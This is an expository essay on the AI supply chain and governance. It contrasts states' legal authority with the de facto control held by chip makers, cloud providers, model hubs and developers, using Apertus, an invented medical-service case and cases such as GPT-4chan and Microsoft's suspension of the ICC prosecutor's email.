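# Legal authority and de facto control in AI supply chains

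## How AI systems are built and distributed

The AI supply chain is the series of stages through which organisations turn chips, data centres and datasets into artificial intelligence (AI) systems and deliver them to users. Governments make the laws, but companies, universities and online communities run most of the stages, and their decisions determine much of what others can build or use. The lawmakers and the builders are often in different countries, so a regulator may have full authority over an AI service that its citizens buy but none over the people who trained the model inside it.

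*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) describes the supply chain as a network rather than a line. In the paper's terms, an organisation is upstream of another if it supplies something the other needs for its AI work, and the recipient is downstream. The paper uses public documents from November 2022 to October 2026 to identify about 9,700 organisations, some of which hold several positions at once. A cloud company, for example, may rent out chips, train its own models and sell applications to the public. The network also has loops, since what users type can be used to train the next model.

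The stages are easier to see in a single system. Apertus is a language model, a program that writes text by predicting one fragment at a time. Two Swiss universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, built it with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) and released Apertus 1.5 on 24 July 2026. It is not among the strongest models, and Imanol Schlag, one of the project's leaders, says in the CSCS release notice (2026) that Apertus is "not about competing with frontier models". It is a useful example because its makers, unlike the companies with the strongest models, publish nearly everything about how they made it.

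### Chips and data centres

Training a model requires a vast number of multiplications and additions, most of which can run in parallel. Ordinary processors became impractical for this, the OECD explains, and chips that do many calculations at once replaced them, mainly graphics processing units (GPUs), originally designed to process images. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS) places these processors at the base of the AI supply chain, along with the high-bandwidth memory chips that supply them with data.

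The Apertus team used Nvidia's GH200 chip. Nvidia, an American company, designs its chips but has other companies make them, chiefly TSMC in Taiwan. TSMC in turn depends on machines from the Dutch company ASML to print circuits on silicon. The Henry Fund (2025), an investment fund at the University of Iowa, lists Nvidia's heavy reliance on TSMC among the risks of owning Nvidia shares. Memory comes from other companies, and Nvidia announced a multiyear partnership with one of them, SK hynix of South Korea, with its results for the quarter to July 2026.

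A developer needs these chips by the thousand, in a building that can power, cool and connect them. The Apertus team used Alps, a Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputer at CSCS in Lugano. According to *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026), its main section holds 10,752 GH200 chips, four to a node (one computer in the cluster). Few developers have access to a national supercomputer, and many rent from a compute provider such as Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure or Google Cloud. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) describes these three as indispensable to the organisations downstream of them.

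Whoever runs a supercomputer also decides who can use it and when. The technical report *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki et al., 2026) describes about two weeks in the middle of the project when another user's job needed all of the Alps supercomputer. During that time, the team continued its work at night and on weekends.

### Data and training

Most of the training text for Apertus 1.5 consists of filtered copies of public web pages, which other organisations had already collected and cleaned. In the early stages of training, a single dataset from Hugging Face, the company that runs the best-known website for sharing models and data, made up 47.5% of the text. In the final stage, more than a fifth came from two datasets published by Nvidia, which also designed the chips.

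Images were harder to collect. Many image datasets are only lists of web addresses, so the team had to download the images itself. Some of the addresses were on security blacklists, and the repeated requests eventually led internet service providers to block an IP address that all the supercomputing centre's users shared. The team stopped collecting until it had built a better filter. Commercial developers do similar work with larger budgets, and they also pay specialists such as Scale AI and Mercor to find or label data.

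Training uses the data to set a model's weights, the billions of adjustable numbers in a long, fixed sequence of arithmetic. The weights start out random. The training program feeds in a large batch of text, and the model predicts each next token (a word or part of a word). The program then measures the error over the whole batch and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. It repeats this with fresh batches until the model has processed trillions of tokens. The larger Apertus model has 70 billion weights and the smaller 8 billion. The team trained version 1.0 from scratch on 15 trillion tokens. For version 1.5, it continued training from those weights, with 2 trillion more tokens for the larger model and 4 trillion for the smaller.

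The computing power this takes is called compute and is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single multiplication or addition. Xu and colleagues publish enough figures to calculate it. For the larger model, they ran 2,048 chips for about 730 hours, or 1.5 million GPU-hours. In the longest stage, each chip averaged 257 trillion operations and 562 tokens a second, or about 460 billion operations per token. Processing 2 trillion tokens therefore took roughly 9 × 10²³ FLOP. At the same number of operations per token, the original training on 15 trillion tokens would have taken about 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

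The team had planned to train the larger model on twice as many tokens, but compute was scarce and it cut the run short to free chips for its next project. Xu and colleagues think this partly explains why the larger model handles images and sound hardly better than one a ninth of its size.

At this point the model can continue a text plausibly but is not yet a good assistant. So the developer trains it further on questions with good answers, problems whose solutions a program can check, and pairs of answers in which one is better. About 16,000 of the 3.7 million examples for Apertus train the model to refuse harmful requests, and the developers reinforce that behaviour in a later stage. Closed commercial models go through much the same steps.

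Training produces a file containing the model's weights. For the larger model, this file is about 132 gigabytes, which a connection of 100 megabits a second can transfer in about three hours. Anyone who has the file and a powerful enough computer can run the model without the supercomputer, the datasets or the people that produced it.

### Adaptation by others

An organisation can adapt a general model to do one job well by continuing its training on a smaller, specialised dataset. This is called fine-tuning, and it changes the model's weights. *AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen et al., 2025) gives the example of an app that transcribes and summarises doctor's visits, which involves four organisations, not counting chip suppliers. One organisation trains a language model, the app's developer fine-tunes it, and two unrelated hospitals supply the data.

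Fine-tuning projects range from small to very large. AI Singapore, a national programme, adapted Apertus to several Southeast Asian languages. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a much larger project by Cursor, which sells a tool for programmers. Cursor started with Kimi K2.5, a model with about a trillion weights from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. It trained the model further, mostly on code, using Nvidia's B300 chips, then gave it coding tasks in a copy of Cursor's own product and rewarded good solutions. Cursor offers the result to programmers as its own model, although much of the model's ability comes from Moonshot's work.

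Anyone who adapts a model needs its weights, or a developer willing to run the fine-tuning on its own machines. They also inherit whatever the developer did to the model. Hopkins and colleagues compare a fine-tuned model to a blended soup, because nobody can take it apart and tell which supplier contributed which trait. If the developer changes its model, products built on it may break in ways that no downstream work can fix.

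People who modify a model after release can also influence its behavior. Further training can remove a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests, so Xu and colleagues argue that developers of open models should judge the danger of a release as if the model would not refuse such requests.

A firm can adapt a model without training it further or changing its weights. It can write instructions that are sent with every request, or connect the model to a search engine over the firm's own documents so that the model answers from them (retrieval-augmented generation). Much ordinary business use works this way.

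### Distribution and use

A developer can let others use a model in two ways, and much of the later argument about control depends on which it picks.

A developer can keep the weights on its own or rented servers and offer access over the internet through an application programming interface (API). The model runs in the data centre, so the customer's software sends requests and receives answers but never receives the weights. The developer, or the company that hosts the model for it, can charge for, record or refuse each request, and can change the model or cut off a customer at any time. A model that others can reach only as an online service is called a closed model. OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude are examples, and Xu and colleagues observe that the most capable language models are available only in this way.

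A developer can also publish a model's weights for download, usually on a model hub, a website where users exchange models and datasets. Hugging Face is the main example. A model whose weights anyone can download is an open-weight model, whatever the terms of its licence. *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* (Ibrahim, 2026), a Swissinfo article, distinguishes models such as Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen, whose developers release the weights but not necessarily the data and training code, from Apertus, whose developers release all three. Releasing the data and code matters less for control over use than releasing the weights, because the weights alone are enough to run and change a model.

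Models with published weights can also be offered through an API. The telecoms company Swisscom hosts Apertus for customers who do not want to run it themselves (Swisscom, 2025), and CSCS offers an API to Swiss academics. Unlike users of a closed model, users who dislike the host's terms can download the weights and stop using the host.

Hugging Face asks users to accept the Apertus team's acceptable use policy before they download the model, and it records their acceptance. This does little to restrict access. Somebody has already uploaded *Apertus 1.5 8B*, a text-only conversion of the smaller model, and users who accept the same policy get access to that copy "automatically and immediately". Ibrahim reports that users had downloaded Apertus more than four million times by September 2026. The project's community lead, Oleg Lavrovsky, knew of at least 70 outside deployments and over a hundred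 derivative versions. Downloads are a poor measure of use, but a gap that large suggests that the makers know little about where their model runs.

The deployer is the last organisation in the chain, the one that uses the system in its own product or work. The Italian-speaking canton of Ticino has to translate sensitive documents between many languages, especially in its migration office. EPFL's *Apertus powers in-house AI translation for Ticino* describes how the canton's computer centre installed a translation tool built on Apertus. The documents stay in-house, whereas with a closed model behind an API, the canton would have had to send them to whoever runs the model.

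Deployers add their own components, which can fail. The Zurich agency Liip tried Apertus in a service that answers residents' questions about the city, and got a wrong figure for Zurich's population. Ibrahim writes that the error was not solely the model's fault, because Liip's search software had failed to pick out the most recent source. A user of the service could not have known this. Brown (2023), in *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains*, a paper for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, warns about faults that arise earlier in the supply chain, which small companies that deal directly with customers may lack the power, access or skill to fix.

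### An invented case

Real chains are long and their contracts mostly private, so a simplified one will serve for the arguments that follow.

A developer in country A trains a language model. It has no data centre, so it rents chips in country B from a compute provider based in country C. After training, the developer publishes the weights on a model hub that another company runs from C. A small firm in country D downloads the weights, fine-tunes the model on medical leaflets and sells a service that answers parents' questions about medicines. The service gives some wrong doses, and children in D fall ill.

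D's regulator clearly has legal authority over the harm, because the children, the firm's directors and the firm's bank account are all in D. It can fine the firm or shut down the service. But the wrong doses may come from a dataset the developer used, the way it trained the model, the leaflets or the firm's own software, and the firm may be unable to find out which. If the firm closes, a competitor can download the same model file the next day. The developer has no contract with anyone in D and may never have heard of the firm. The compute provider rented out machines months earlier. The hub could take the model down, but copies would remain on other people's computers.

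D could pass a law that binds foreign developers. Hacker, Krishnan and Mauer, in *Global AI Governance*, note that the EU has done so in its AI Act, and that international law may well permit it. They doubt that a small state could enforce such a law against a powerful technology company, because it usually cannot reach the people responsible or the company's assets. It can enforce the law against local deployers, so D's regulator can act against the firm. It is harder to see how the regulator could change the behaviour of the developer, the compute provider and the hub, none of which has an office in D.

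## Legal authority, de facto control and leverage

The regulator in D has the law behind it and almost no influence over anyone outside D. Three terms help to describe its position.

A legal governor is a body, usually a state or the EU, with recognised authority to make binding rules on AI. This authority does not depend on whether anyone obeys the rules, so D's parliament would still be a legal governor even if every foreign company ignored its rules.

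A de facto governor is an actor whose decisions determine what others can do with AI because they have no practical way around those decisions, whether or not the law gives it that role. A developer that cuts off an API customer has little control over that customer if a rival sells an equally good model, but a great deal if the customer has built its whole product on the developer's model. The same body can have both legal authority and de facto control. For example, a government that owns a supercomputer makes law for everyone on its territory and also decides which researchers get time on the machine.

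Leverage is the ability to change what another actor does without losing more than one is willing to lose. This limit matters because carrying out a threat would often do too much harm to the actor making it. A government may have the technical means to block every foreign AI service, but if its own hospitals and banks rely on those services it probably won't, and the companies know that. Leverage can also run in both directions, since a company can threaten to leave a country just as the country can threaten to expel it. Power, as Lazar (2022) defines it in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, is instead "one-way control", the ability to shape other people's options without their being able to do the same to you.

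### Making law and enforcing it

International lawyers divide a state's jurisdiction into three powers. Jurisdiction to prescribe is the power to make rules that apply to people or conduct. Jurisdiction to adjudicate is the power to bring a case before the state's courts. Jurisdiction to enforce is the power to make people comply, for example by arresting them, searching their offices or seizing their money. A state can often apply its rules to people abroad if their conduct has a real connection to it, such as causing harm on its territory. It can enforce those rules on another state's territory only if that state consents.

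In the classic case, a French steamer, the *Lotus*, hit a Turkish ship on the high seas in 1926, and eight people on the Turkish ship died. The *Lotus* went on to Constantinople, where the Turkish authorities arrested and tried the French officer of the watch. France objected, and in 1927 the Permanent Court of International Justice ruled in Turkey's favour. The court held that states have wide freedom to apply their laws and use their courts for events abroad, but that no state may exercise its power on another's territory without a rule that permits it. If the *Lotus* had sailed home to France instead, the same Turkish law would have applied, but the Turkish authorities could not have arrested the officer there.

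D is in the position Turkey would have been in if the Lotus had never docked there. D's parliament can bind the developer, and its courts can rule on the parents' claim even if the developer doesn't appear. A court in A might help the parents collect damages, but courts in many countries refuse to enforce another state's fines and regulatory orders. To enforce those, D would need a treaty or the cooperation of A's government.

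Paul Nemitz, an adviser to the European Commission, observes that large corporations also have the advantage of moving easily across borders, while the agencies that enforce the law are small, poorly funded and limited to their own territories (cited in Veitch, 2025, *Algorithmic A-Legality*).

### Private actors as governors

Legal scholars have argued for decades that companies and other private bodies can govern. *Lawrence Lessig on the increasing regulation of cyberspace* (Lessig, 2000), an essay in Harvard University's magazine, is an early statement of this view for computing. It argues that software regulates because it determines what people can do online. The internet's basic protocols, TCP/IP, pass data between networks without identifying what the data contain or who is sending them. This made it hard for Germany to keep out Nazi speech, whatever German law required.

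Lessig argued that the internet could be regulated, contrary to what many people then thought, because programmers could change its code. Companies were already adding tools to identify users and rate content, without any government mandate. The details of such tools were political choices. An online certificate could prove only that its holder was an adult, or it could also reveal the holder's name, address and profession. Lessig therefore rejected the idea that keeping governments out left people free: "when government steps aside, it's not as if nothing takes its place." A developer that trains its model to refuse certain questions regulates in this sense, since the user gets no answer even if the question is legal.

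Julia Black, a law professor at the London School of Economics, asked what "regulation" means once it no longer refers only to the state. *Decentring regulation* (Black, 2001) and *Critical Reflections on Regulation* (Black, 2002) describe a world in which no single actor has the knowledge or power to solve a problem alone, and people and companies go on behaving in their own ways whatever the regulator intends. Black also discusses the idea that agencies such as Moody's regulate governments by rating their bonds. She defines regulation, in essence, as a "sustained and focused attempt to alter the behaviour of others" according to some standard or purpose. This definition covers private actors but excludes market forces and culture, because nobody intends their effects.

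Two decades after the internet reached the public, the largest platforms used large numbers of people to do what Lessig had attributed to code. *The New Governors* (Klonick, 2018) examines how companies such as Facebook decide which posts to remove. American law left them almost free to choose, since the constitutional protection of speech restrains only the government, and Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act gives platforms broad immunity for what users post. They nevertheless built something resembling a legal system, with regularly revised rules and trained people who apply them. Klonick calls these platforms systems of governance and notes that they have little direct accountability to their users. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) describes private power over AI in similar terms, as "de facto public authority without the ordinary pathways of public authorization".

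Model hubs soon faced the same decisions with much less preparation. *Moderating model marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2024) describes the case of GPT-4chan. In 2022 the researcher and YouTuber Yannic Kilcher trained an open model on more than 130 million posts from a notoriously racist section of the message board 4chan. He let the model post there over 30,000 times and uploaded it to Hugging Face, which had no content policy for such a case. The company's chief executive first suggested that the model could stay if Kilcher added warnings and made it harder for casual visitors to use, but the staff eventually blocked access completely. No legislature had voted on the matter, and one user objected that "a model is a tool", but the decision was final for anyone who wanted the model from Hugging Face.

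These accounts all show private actors making their own decisions, but states also use private actors to carry out state decisions. *Theorizing Regulatory Intermediaries* (Abbott, Levi-Faur and Snidal, 2017) adds a third party, the intermediary, to the usual picture of a regulator and its target. The regulator uses the intermediary for something the regulator itself lacks, such as access to the target, technical knowledge, independence or public trust. The US Food and Drug Administration, for example, has too few inspectors for all imported food, so it relies on private auditors accredited by other independent bodies. Intermediaries also fail, as when a factory in Karachi burned down in 2012 shortly after accredited private auditors had certified it.

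Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponized Interdependence*, explain why a few states can use private networks against other states. Networks such as those for payments and data tend to grow unevenly, so a few hubs end up with most of the connections. They argue that a state with effective jurisdiction over a hub, and with domestic institutions suited to using it, can collect information that passes through the hub or deny others access to it.

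Their main example is SWIFT, the Belgium-based network that banks use to send each other payment messages. According to a summary on Lawfare, American agencies used SWIFT data after the attacks of 11 September 2001 to go after organisations funding terrorist groups. In 2012 the United States and Europe forced SWIFT to cut off Iranian banks. Iran had undisputed legal authority over its banks throughout, but no control over the network that connected them to foreign banks.

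### Market power, delegated enforcement and slow law

Market power is the ability to keep prices high without losing too many customers. A chip maker may have a lot of market power and still leave buyers free to train whatever they like. It becomes a de facto governor when it chooses among buyers or uses, for instance by deciding who gets the first deliveries during a shortage. The boundary is not sharp, because a price that nobody in D can pay excludes D as effectively as a refusal to sell, although a subsidy would help only with the price. An organization can also govern without market power. For example, a university may end other people's projects by withdrawing a free dataset.

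Sometimes a company enforces a decision that a state has made. When SWIFT cut off the Iranian banks, the decision belonged to the governments that had pressured it. One useful test of whether a company is acting as a regulatory intermediary is whether it would take the customer back if the state withdrew its order. Many cases are mixed because intermediaries also interpret vague rules, a task that Abbott and colleagues include in the role. If an export rule is unclear and a cloud company turns away every customer from a region to be safe, the state is responsible for the rule and the company for any refusals the rule didn't require. The company's ability to monitor and refuse customers doesn't depend on who directs it. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that a provider able to enforce a state's export controls could do similar monitoring for a community that shares its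 computing power.

The common complaint that law lags behind technology fits problems that lawmakers can solve by updating the law. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (Chesterman 2026), a review of Matthijs Maas's book on global AI governance, gives the example of maritime law, which long defined a ship as a "manned" vessel. Lawmakers can fix that by amending the definition, but amending D's medical law would not bring the foreign developer within D's reach.

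Veitch goes beyond the claim that law is slow and argues that AI systems that act autonomously will escape the categories of legal and illegal altogether, because they are not legal persons and sanctions don't influence them. But the companies that train, host and sell such systems are legal persons. In the invented case, nobody doubts that the wrong doses break the law, but D has trouble when it tries to do something about them.

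### Three borderline cases

Suspending a customer can amount to de facto governance of AI, depending on the supplier's reason and how easily the customer can go elsewhere. Suppose a cloud company suspends a start-up that trains models on its machines. If the start-up hasn't paid its bill, the company is acting as any creditor would, and it would be strange to call this governing AI. If the start-up was building face recognition and the company's terms forbid it, the company has made a rule about AI and enforced it. The start-up may be able to move to another provider in an afternoon, in which case the suspension is only an inconvenience. If the large providers all have the same rule, or the start-up can't move its data in time, the suspension ends the project.

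In the second case, which involves no money, a volunteer maintains a free software library on which thousands of AI projects depend. A chip company offers a change that would make the library work on its new chip, and she refuses because she has no way to test it. The licence allows anyone to fork the code, meaning to copy it and make the change themselves. A large company can maintain its own copy for years, but a student who has bought the chip probably can't, and other packages may work only with the original. The volunteer therefore has de facto control over the shared version, but only limited control over what others can run.

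Black's definition would probably exclude her, because she isn't trying to change anyone's behaviour. She would meet Lazar's more easily, since he defines governing as settling, implementing and enforcing the norms that determine how an institution functions, and a software project could count as an institution. Effects are a better guide than motives here, because a government that wants the library to support the new chip needs to know who can refuse, even if that person would refuse only for lack of time.

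In the last case, a payment company tells a website that hosts image-generating models to remove those designed to undress real people or lose its card payments. The payment company supplies no chips, data or models and may know little about AI. If the website gives in, its own staff still choose which models to list, but the payment company has leverage over them. If no other payment company will take the website and it can't survive without one, the first one is the de facto governor of what users can get there. Its influence stops at the website, because the people who made the models can move them to a free site that needs no payment company.

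### Why authority and leverage come apart

The view that most states have authority over AI without matching leverage rests on three premises. First, those who hold the inputs largely determine what AI can do. Second, most states neither own the inputs nor can compel the owners. Third, a rule changes little if the state cannot enforce it against the people it addresses.

There is good evidence for the first premise. Chesterman observes that private firms make many of the most consequential decisions about the strongest models, including what to build, how quickly, with what safeguards and when to release it. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* likewise argues that organisations with the most computing power also set the agenda of what gets built and evaluated. But holding an input gives control only while the holder can withhold it. Kilcher needed nobody's permission to make GPT-4chan,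 because the original model and the 4chan posts were already public. The premise therefore holds for scarce chips and closed models but is much weaker for published weights, whose makers can't choose who uses them or for what.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that countries in the "Compute South", whose data centres are better suited to running models than training them, are less able to shape how AI develops. Countries in the "Compute Desert", which have no suitable data centres, have little prospect of influencing AI through computing power.

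The most serious objection to this argument is that a state can put pressure on a company without owning its data centres. Chesterman argues that states keep formidable powers over markets, infrastructure, strategic inputs and firms themselves. Companies need customers, staff and property, all of which are in some state's territory. A government can ban a product, refuse a building permit, tax profits or arrest a director who enters the country.

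State D's leverage over a company depends on what it demands. Suppose the company earns $10 million a year in D. It will add a warning label that costs $200,000 if D demands one, but if D demands that it retrain its model for $50 million, it will probably leave unless it expects D's market to grow or other countries to make the same demand. Its decision also depends on whether it believes the threat. If half of D's clinics use the service, the company may doubt that the government would switch it off. So D has leverage when complying would cost the company less than losing D's market, and when D could manage without the service. A developer that gives its weights away may have no income in D for the state to threaten.

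The objection therefore refutes the second premise as a general claim, since almost any state can obtain cheap concessions from a company that sells there. It does not refute the narrower premise that few states can force companies to make expensive changes to how they build models.

The most impressive examples of state power come from the United States, where many of the important companies are based. Chesterman cites its export controls on advanced chips, which have limited other countries' access to the computing power that the strongest models require. Even in the United States, how this power is used depends on who is in office. In January 2025 the Biden administration also placed controls on the weights of some closed models. The Trump administration declined to enforce that rule and moved to rescind it, but kept and adapted the chip controls.

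People obey laws that nobody could enforce against them more often than the third premise implies. A foreign developer may follow D's rules because its investors or large customers expect it to, or because one version for the whole world is cheaper than many. But a company that complies voluntarily can choose which rules to follow, and it is likely to drop the expensive ones first.

A state can also direct its rules at people or organisations it can reach more easily. D could order local internet providers to block a service, or allow its clinics to buy only systems that an approved laboratory has tested. This is often sensible, and it is the kind of indirect regulation that Abbott and colleagues describe. But the rule works by addressing people whom D can reach, so D still lacks direct control over the developer. Those people also bear the cost, and the clinics may end up paying for tests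 that the developer could have done once for everyone.

With these corrections, the conclusion is that most states have full authority but only partial leverage, which is strongest over local deployers and weakest over model developers. Some would say this is enough, because harm usually happens where someone uses a system, and the state has control there. That is reasonable for a medicine service with an office in D, but it helps less when a fraudster abroad uses a model to deceive people, or when the fault is in weights that every deployer in the country shares.

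### Permit, see, stop and undo

Leverage varies so much between stages and demands that it helps to examine one actor at a time. Black (2003) did this for British finance in *Mapping the contours of contemporary financial services regulation*, asking what capacities each actor had and what regulatory functions it performed or could perform. For AI, the four main questions are whether others need the actor's consent to begin an activity, and whether the actor can see what they are doing, stop them once they have started, and undo the result.

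The first three correspond to a test that Black borrows from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and organisms. Any system of control has to set standards, gather information and change behaviour. The fourth is necessary because AI models are files that people can copy. Hugging Face didn't review GPT-4chan before Kilcher uploaded it, so it had not exercised any power to permit. It could see the model and stop further downloads, but it could not undo the downloads that had already happened.

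What D's regulator can do depends on whom it is dealing with. It could require a licence for any service that gives medical advice in D, and the small firm would have to apply. It cannot make the developer in A ask for consent before training a model, or make the hub do so before publishing one. It could forbid people in D to download the weights, but it would be unlikely to notice when they did.

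It can demand the firm's software, its records and the medical leaflets the firm used for fine-tuning, and it can test the model itself because the weights are public. It might find out which model gives the wrong doses by comparing the original with the fine-tuned one. It cannot make the developer hand over the training data, which might explain the errors. It also cannot make the hub reveal who else in D has downloaded the model, so it doesn't know how many similar services to look for.

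The regulator can stop the firm within a day. It can also stop a competitor in D that starts selling the same service, provided it hears about the competitor. If the competitor is abroad, the regulator could order internet providers to block its website, but some users would get around the block. The developer can still publish new versions, and the hub can still distribute the old one.

It can undo very little of the harm. It can make the firm warn every customer and compensate the families as far as the firm can afford to, but it cannot recall the weights, and some of the children may not fully recover.

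## Chip makers and cloud companies

Before the developer in the invented case could train anything, a compute provider had to accept it as a customer, and a chip maker had to sell that provider the chips. Either could have refused. Usually, though, they exercise control by deciding who gets scarce chips first, at what price and on what terms. They can also suspend existing customers.

### Who gets the chips

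*An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, an article in the Yale Law & Policy Review, puts the price of Nvidia's A100 chip, released in 2020, at about $10,000, and the price of the H100, released two years later, at $40,000. Meta trained the largest of its first Llama models on A100s worth about $25 million, and the electricity cost only about $100,000.

Buyers who can pay for AI chips still have to wait their turn. Cassava, a technology company founded by a Zimbabwean billionaire, planned an African data centre for three years before its executives met Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, in California to buy hundreds of chips, according to a New York Times report that the NZ Herald ran in 2025. Microsoft bought about 485,000 Nvidia AI chips in 2024, according to an analyst estimate in *Methodology* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs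 to AI. Epoch AI also assumes that the largest buyers pay less per chip than the average customer.

AI developers who cannot buy chips have to rent them from cloud companies. They can usually pay by the hour when machines are available, or commit to a fixed amount for a year or more to guarantee supply. Renting machines far away can slow down work. Qhala, a Kenyan start-up building a language model for African languages, rents machines outside Africa. Its staff do much of their work in the morning, when most American programmers are asleep and data moves faster.

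Cloud companies also compete with their customers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that the large ones rent out their chips, train models in their own laboratories, and run products such as advertising systems. Google, for example, supplies chips to Anthropic, whose Claude models compete with Google's Gemini. If Google has too few chips for everyone, it has to choose between its customer and its own laboratory. *An Antimonopoly Approach* warns that such companies can favour their own products. Outsiders would find that hard to detect, since Epoch AI cannot tell which of the three uses takes the most compute.

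Customers also accept terms of service, which typically list forbidden uses and let the provider suspend an account that breaks the rules or puts the provider in legal difficulty. When the provider suspends an account, it disables the customer's logins, and the customer loses the rented machines and everything stored on them. For a developer, that may include the training data and the weights of a half-trained model. Even a developer with copies elsewhere loses time and its place in the queue, and one without copies may lose the model.

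### How few companies own the compute

Nvidia's share of the chip market depends on which chips one counts. *An Antimonopoly Approach* cites estimates of 80 to 95 percent, but these are several years old and cover only GPUs, not the chips that Google and Amazon design for their own data centres. Epoch AI counts those too, and said in April 2026 that Nvidia's chips still made up most of the world's AI compute.

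Nvidia has a strong position, but it also depends on a few buyers. In the quarter to January 2026, its five largest cloud and internet customers accounted for slightly over half of its data-centre revenue. Google and Amazon can shift some of their work to their own chips if Nvidia's terms get worse. But one industry analyst claims that a shortage of Google's own chips has forced it to buy Nvidia's in large quantities. A small cloud company or a university has no chips of its own to switch to, so Nvidia has much more control over it.

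Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. It finds that Google had the most, because of its custom chips. Chinese companies together owned just over 5%, less than any one of the largest American owners, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*.

These are estimates, since no public register of chips exists. Epoch AI uses chip makers' reported revenue to work out how many chips they sold, then divides the chips among buyers using company statements and analysts' figures. It expresses each chip's computing power as an equivalent number of Nvidia H100s, based on the maximum number of low-precision calculations the chip can do per second. Real performance varies with the task, and the figure for China omits chips smuggled in despite American export controls.

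Epoch AI counts rented chips as belonging to the cloud company, so OpenAI and Anthropic own very little in these figures, though they use a lot of compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI alone used 10% to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, mostly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, a company that rents out GPUs. Those providers could stop OpenAI's work, but they would lose one of their biggest customers, which gives OpenAI leverage that Qhala lacks.

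Researchers at the University of Oxford studied where customers can rent AI chips. Their method, which the OECD published as *Measuring domestic public cloud compute availability for artificial intelligence*, counts cloud regions, which are clusters of large, connected data centres. They checked the customer websites of nine cloud companies, three each from the United States, China and Europe, and recorded which chips each region offered at the end of 2024. Of 225 regions, 132 had AI chips. Of these 132 regions, American companies ran 87, Chinese companies 39 and European companies six.

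Chinese companies ran 30% of the hubs in the Oxford count but own about 5% of the compute in Epoch AI's. The main reason for the difference is probably that the Oxford count treats small and enormous hubs equally. It also includes as many Chinese companies as American ones and leaves out chips that companies such as Meta keep for themselves. The Oxford figures are a better guide to how many places a customer can rent from, and Epoch AI's to who could train a very large model.

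### Where the machines are, who owns them and who made the chips

The Oxford team also used its count to examine what governments mean when they say they want their own compute. In *AI Compute Sovereignty* (2025), Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu distinguish between how much AI compute is located in a country, the nationality of the companies that own the data centres, and the nationality of the chip suppliers. A country can do well on one measure and badly on the others.

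Britain, for example, hosts AI data centres run by two American companies, CoreWeave and Microsoft. CoreWeave has centres in Crawley and London's Docklands and has committed to a third in Scotland. Microsoft announced a further investment of about £23 billion in autumn 2025. CoreWeave's centres run on GPUs, a market that Nvidia dominates. The Alps supercomputer differs only in that a Swiss public institution owns and runs it.

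British MPs questioned both companies in February 2026 (Business and Trade Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2026). Charlie Maynard asked whether Britain should worry about depending on Microsoft now that the United States had become a less reliable ally. Hugh Milward, a Microsoft vice-president, answered that the infrastructure it builds in Britain "is not on wheels". Maynard replied that he had no complaint about the investment but was worried about American companies' place in Britain's defence and government systems.

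Milward's answer is correct about location. Because the buildings are in Britain, the government can inspect them, tax them and apply British law to what happens inside. It can also seize them, though it might find them hard to run without Microsoft's software and staff. But Microsoft can suspend an account without moving any machines, and some of what British customers use is outside Britain. Milward said that customers could reach about 10,000 AI services through Microsoft's cloud, of which about 1,800 ran on models in Britain.

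Ownership matters to governments because a state can regulate its own nationals, including companies, when they act abroad. The United States can therefore give Microsoft orders about a data centre in Britain. The United States and China both have laws that make their companies hand over data at the government's request, wherever the data are stored. In the Oxford count, 63 of the 87 American-run hubs were outside the United States. Chinese companies ran 19 hubs outside China, and 16 of them used Nvidia chips bought before American restrictions.

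*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi et al., 2026) estimates how far this reach extends, using public reports of 775 built and planned data-centre projects in 123 countries outside the United States, up to the third quarter of 2024. American companies operated 18% of the projects but 48% by investment, because theirs included many of the largest. Domestic companies operated 11% by investment, and the researchers could not identify the operators of another 36%. If American companies have the same share of that 36% as of the rest, their total share is about 75%. Investment, which the paper uses as a proxy for compute, is a rough measure because construction costs differ between countries.

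A data centre at home still offers faster connections, and the host government can inspect and fine its operator. But its location can also expose it to attack. In March 2026, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the Gulf and narrowly missed another, according to *Who controls data controls the future*, an opinion piece in The Korea Times by the head of a technology company. Contracts and ownership rules could not have kept those data centres running.

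Cloud companies now sell "sovereign" services to governments that worry about dependence, for example by promising to keep data within the country. Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* surveys what Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI offer. It finds that these services can increase domestic control over data and infrastructure but often change the form of the dependence. Storing data within the country does not stop a provider from cutting off a customer to comply with a foreign sanctions order.

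### Microsoft cuts off three customers

In 2025 Microsoft faced this problem with two customers, and with a third it acted under its own rules. The first two disputes were mainly about email and office software, but a provider can suspend a rented cluster of chips in much the same way, and an AI developer would find the cluster harder to replace than an email address.

The first dispute concerned Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court (ICC). In February 2025 President Trump imposed sanctions on him, restricting what American companies could do for him. In *Trump's sanctions on ICC prosecutor have halted tribunal's work*, an Associated Press report, Quell (2025) quoted court staff as saying that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address and that he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss provider.

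Microsoft told Danish media that it had been in touch with the ICC throughout "the process that resulted in the disconnection of ...". It also said that it had never stopped or suspended its services to the court. Both statements can be true, because the court could keep its service while one of its officials lost his. Neither statement makes clear who disabled the account. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, would not discuss the exact circumstances, and the court declined to comment, according to heise online's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court*.

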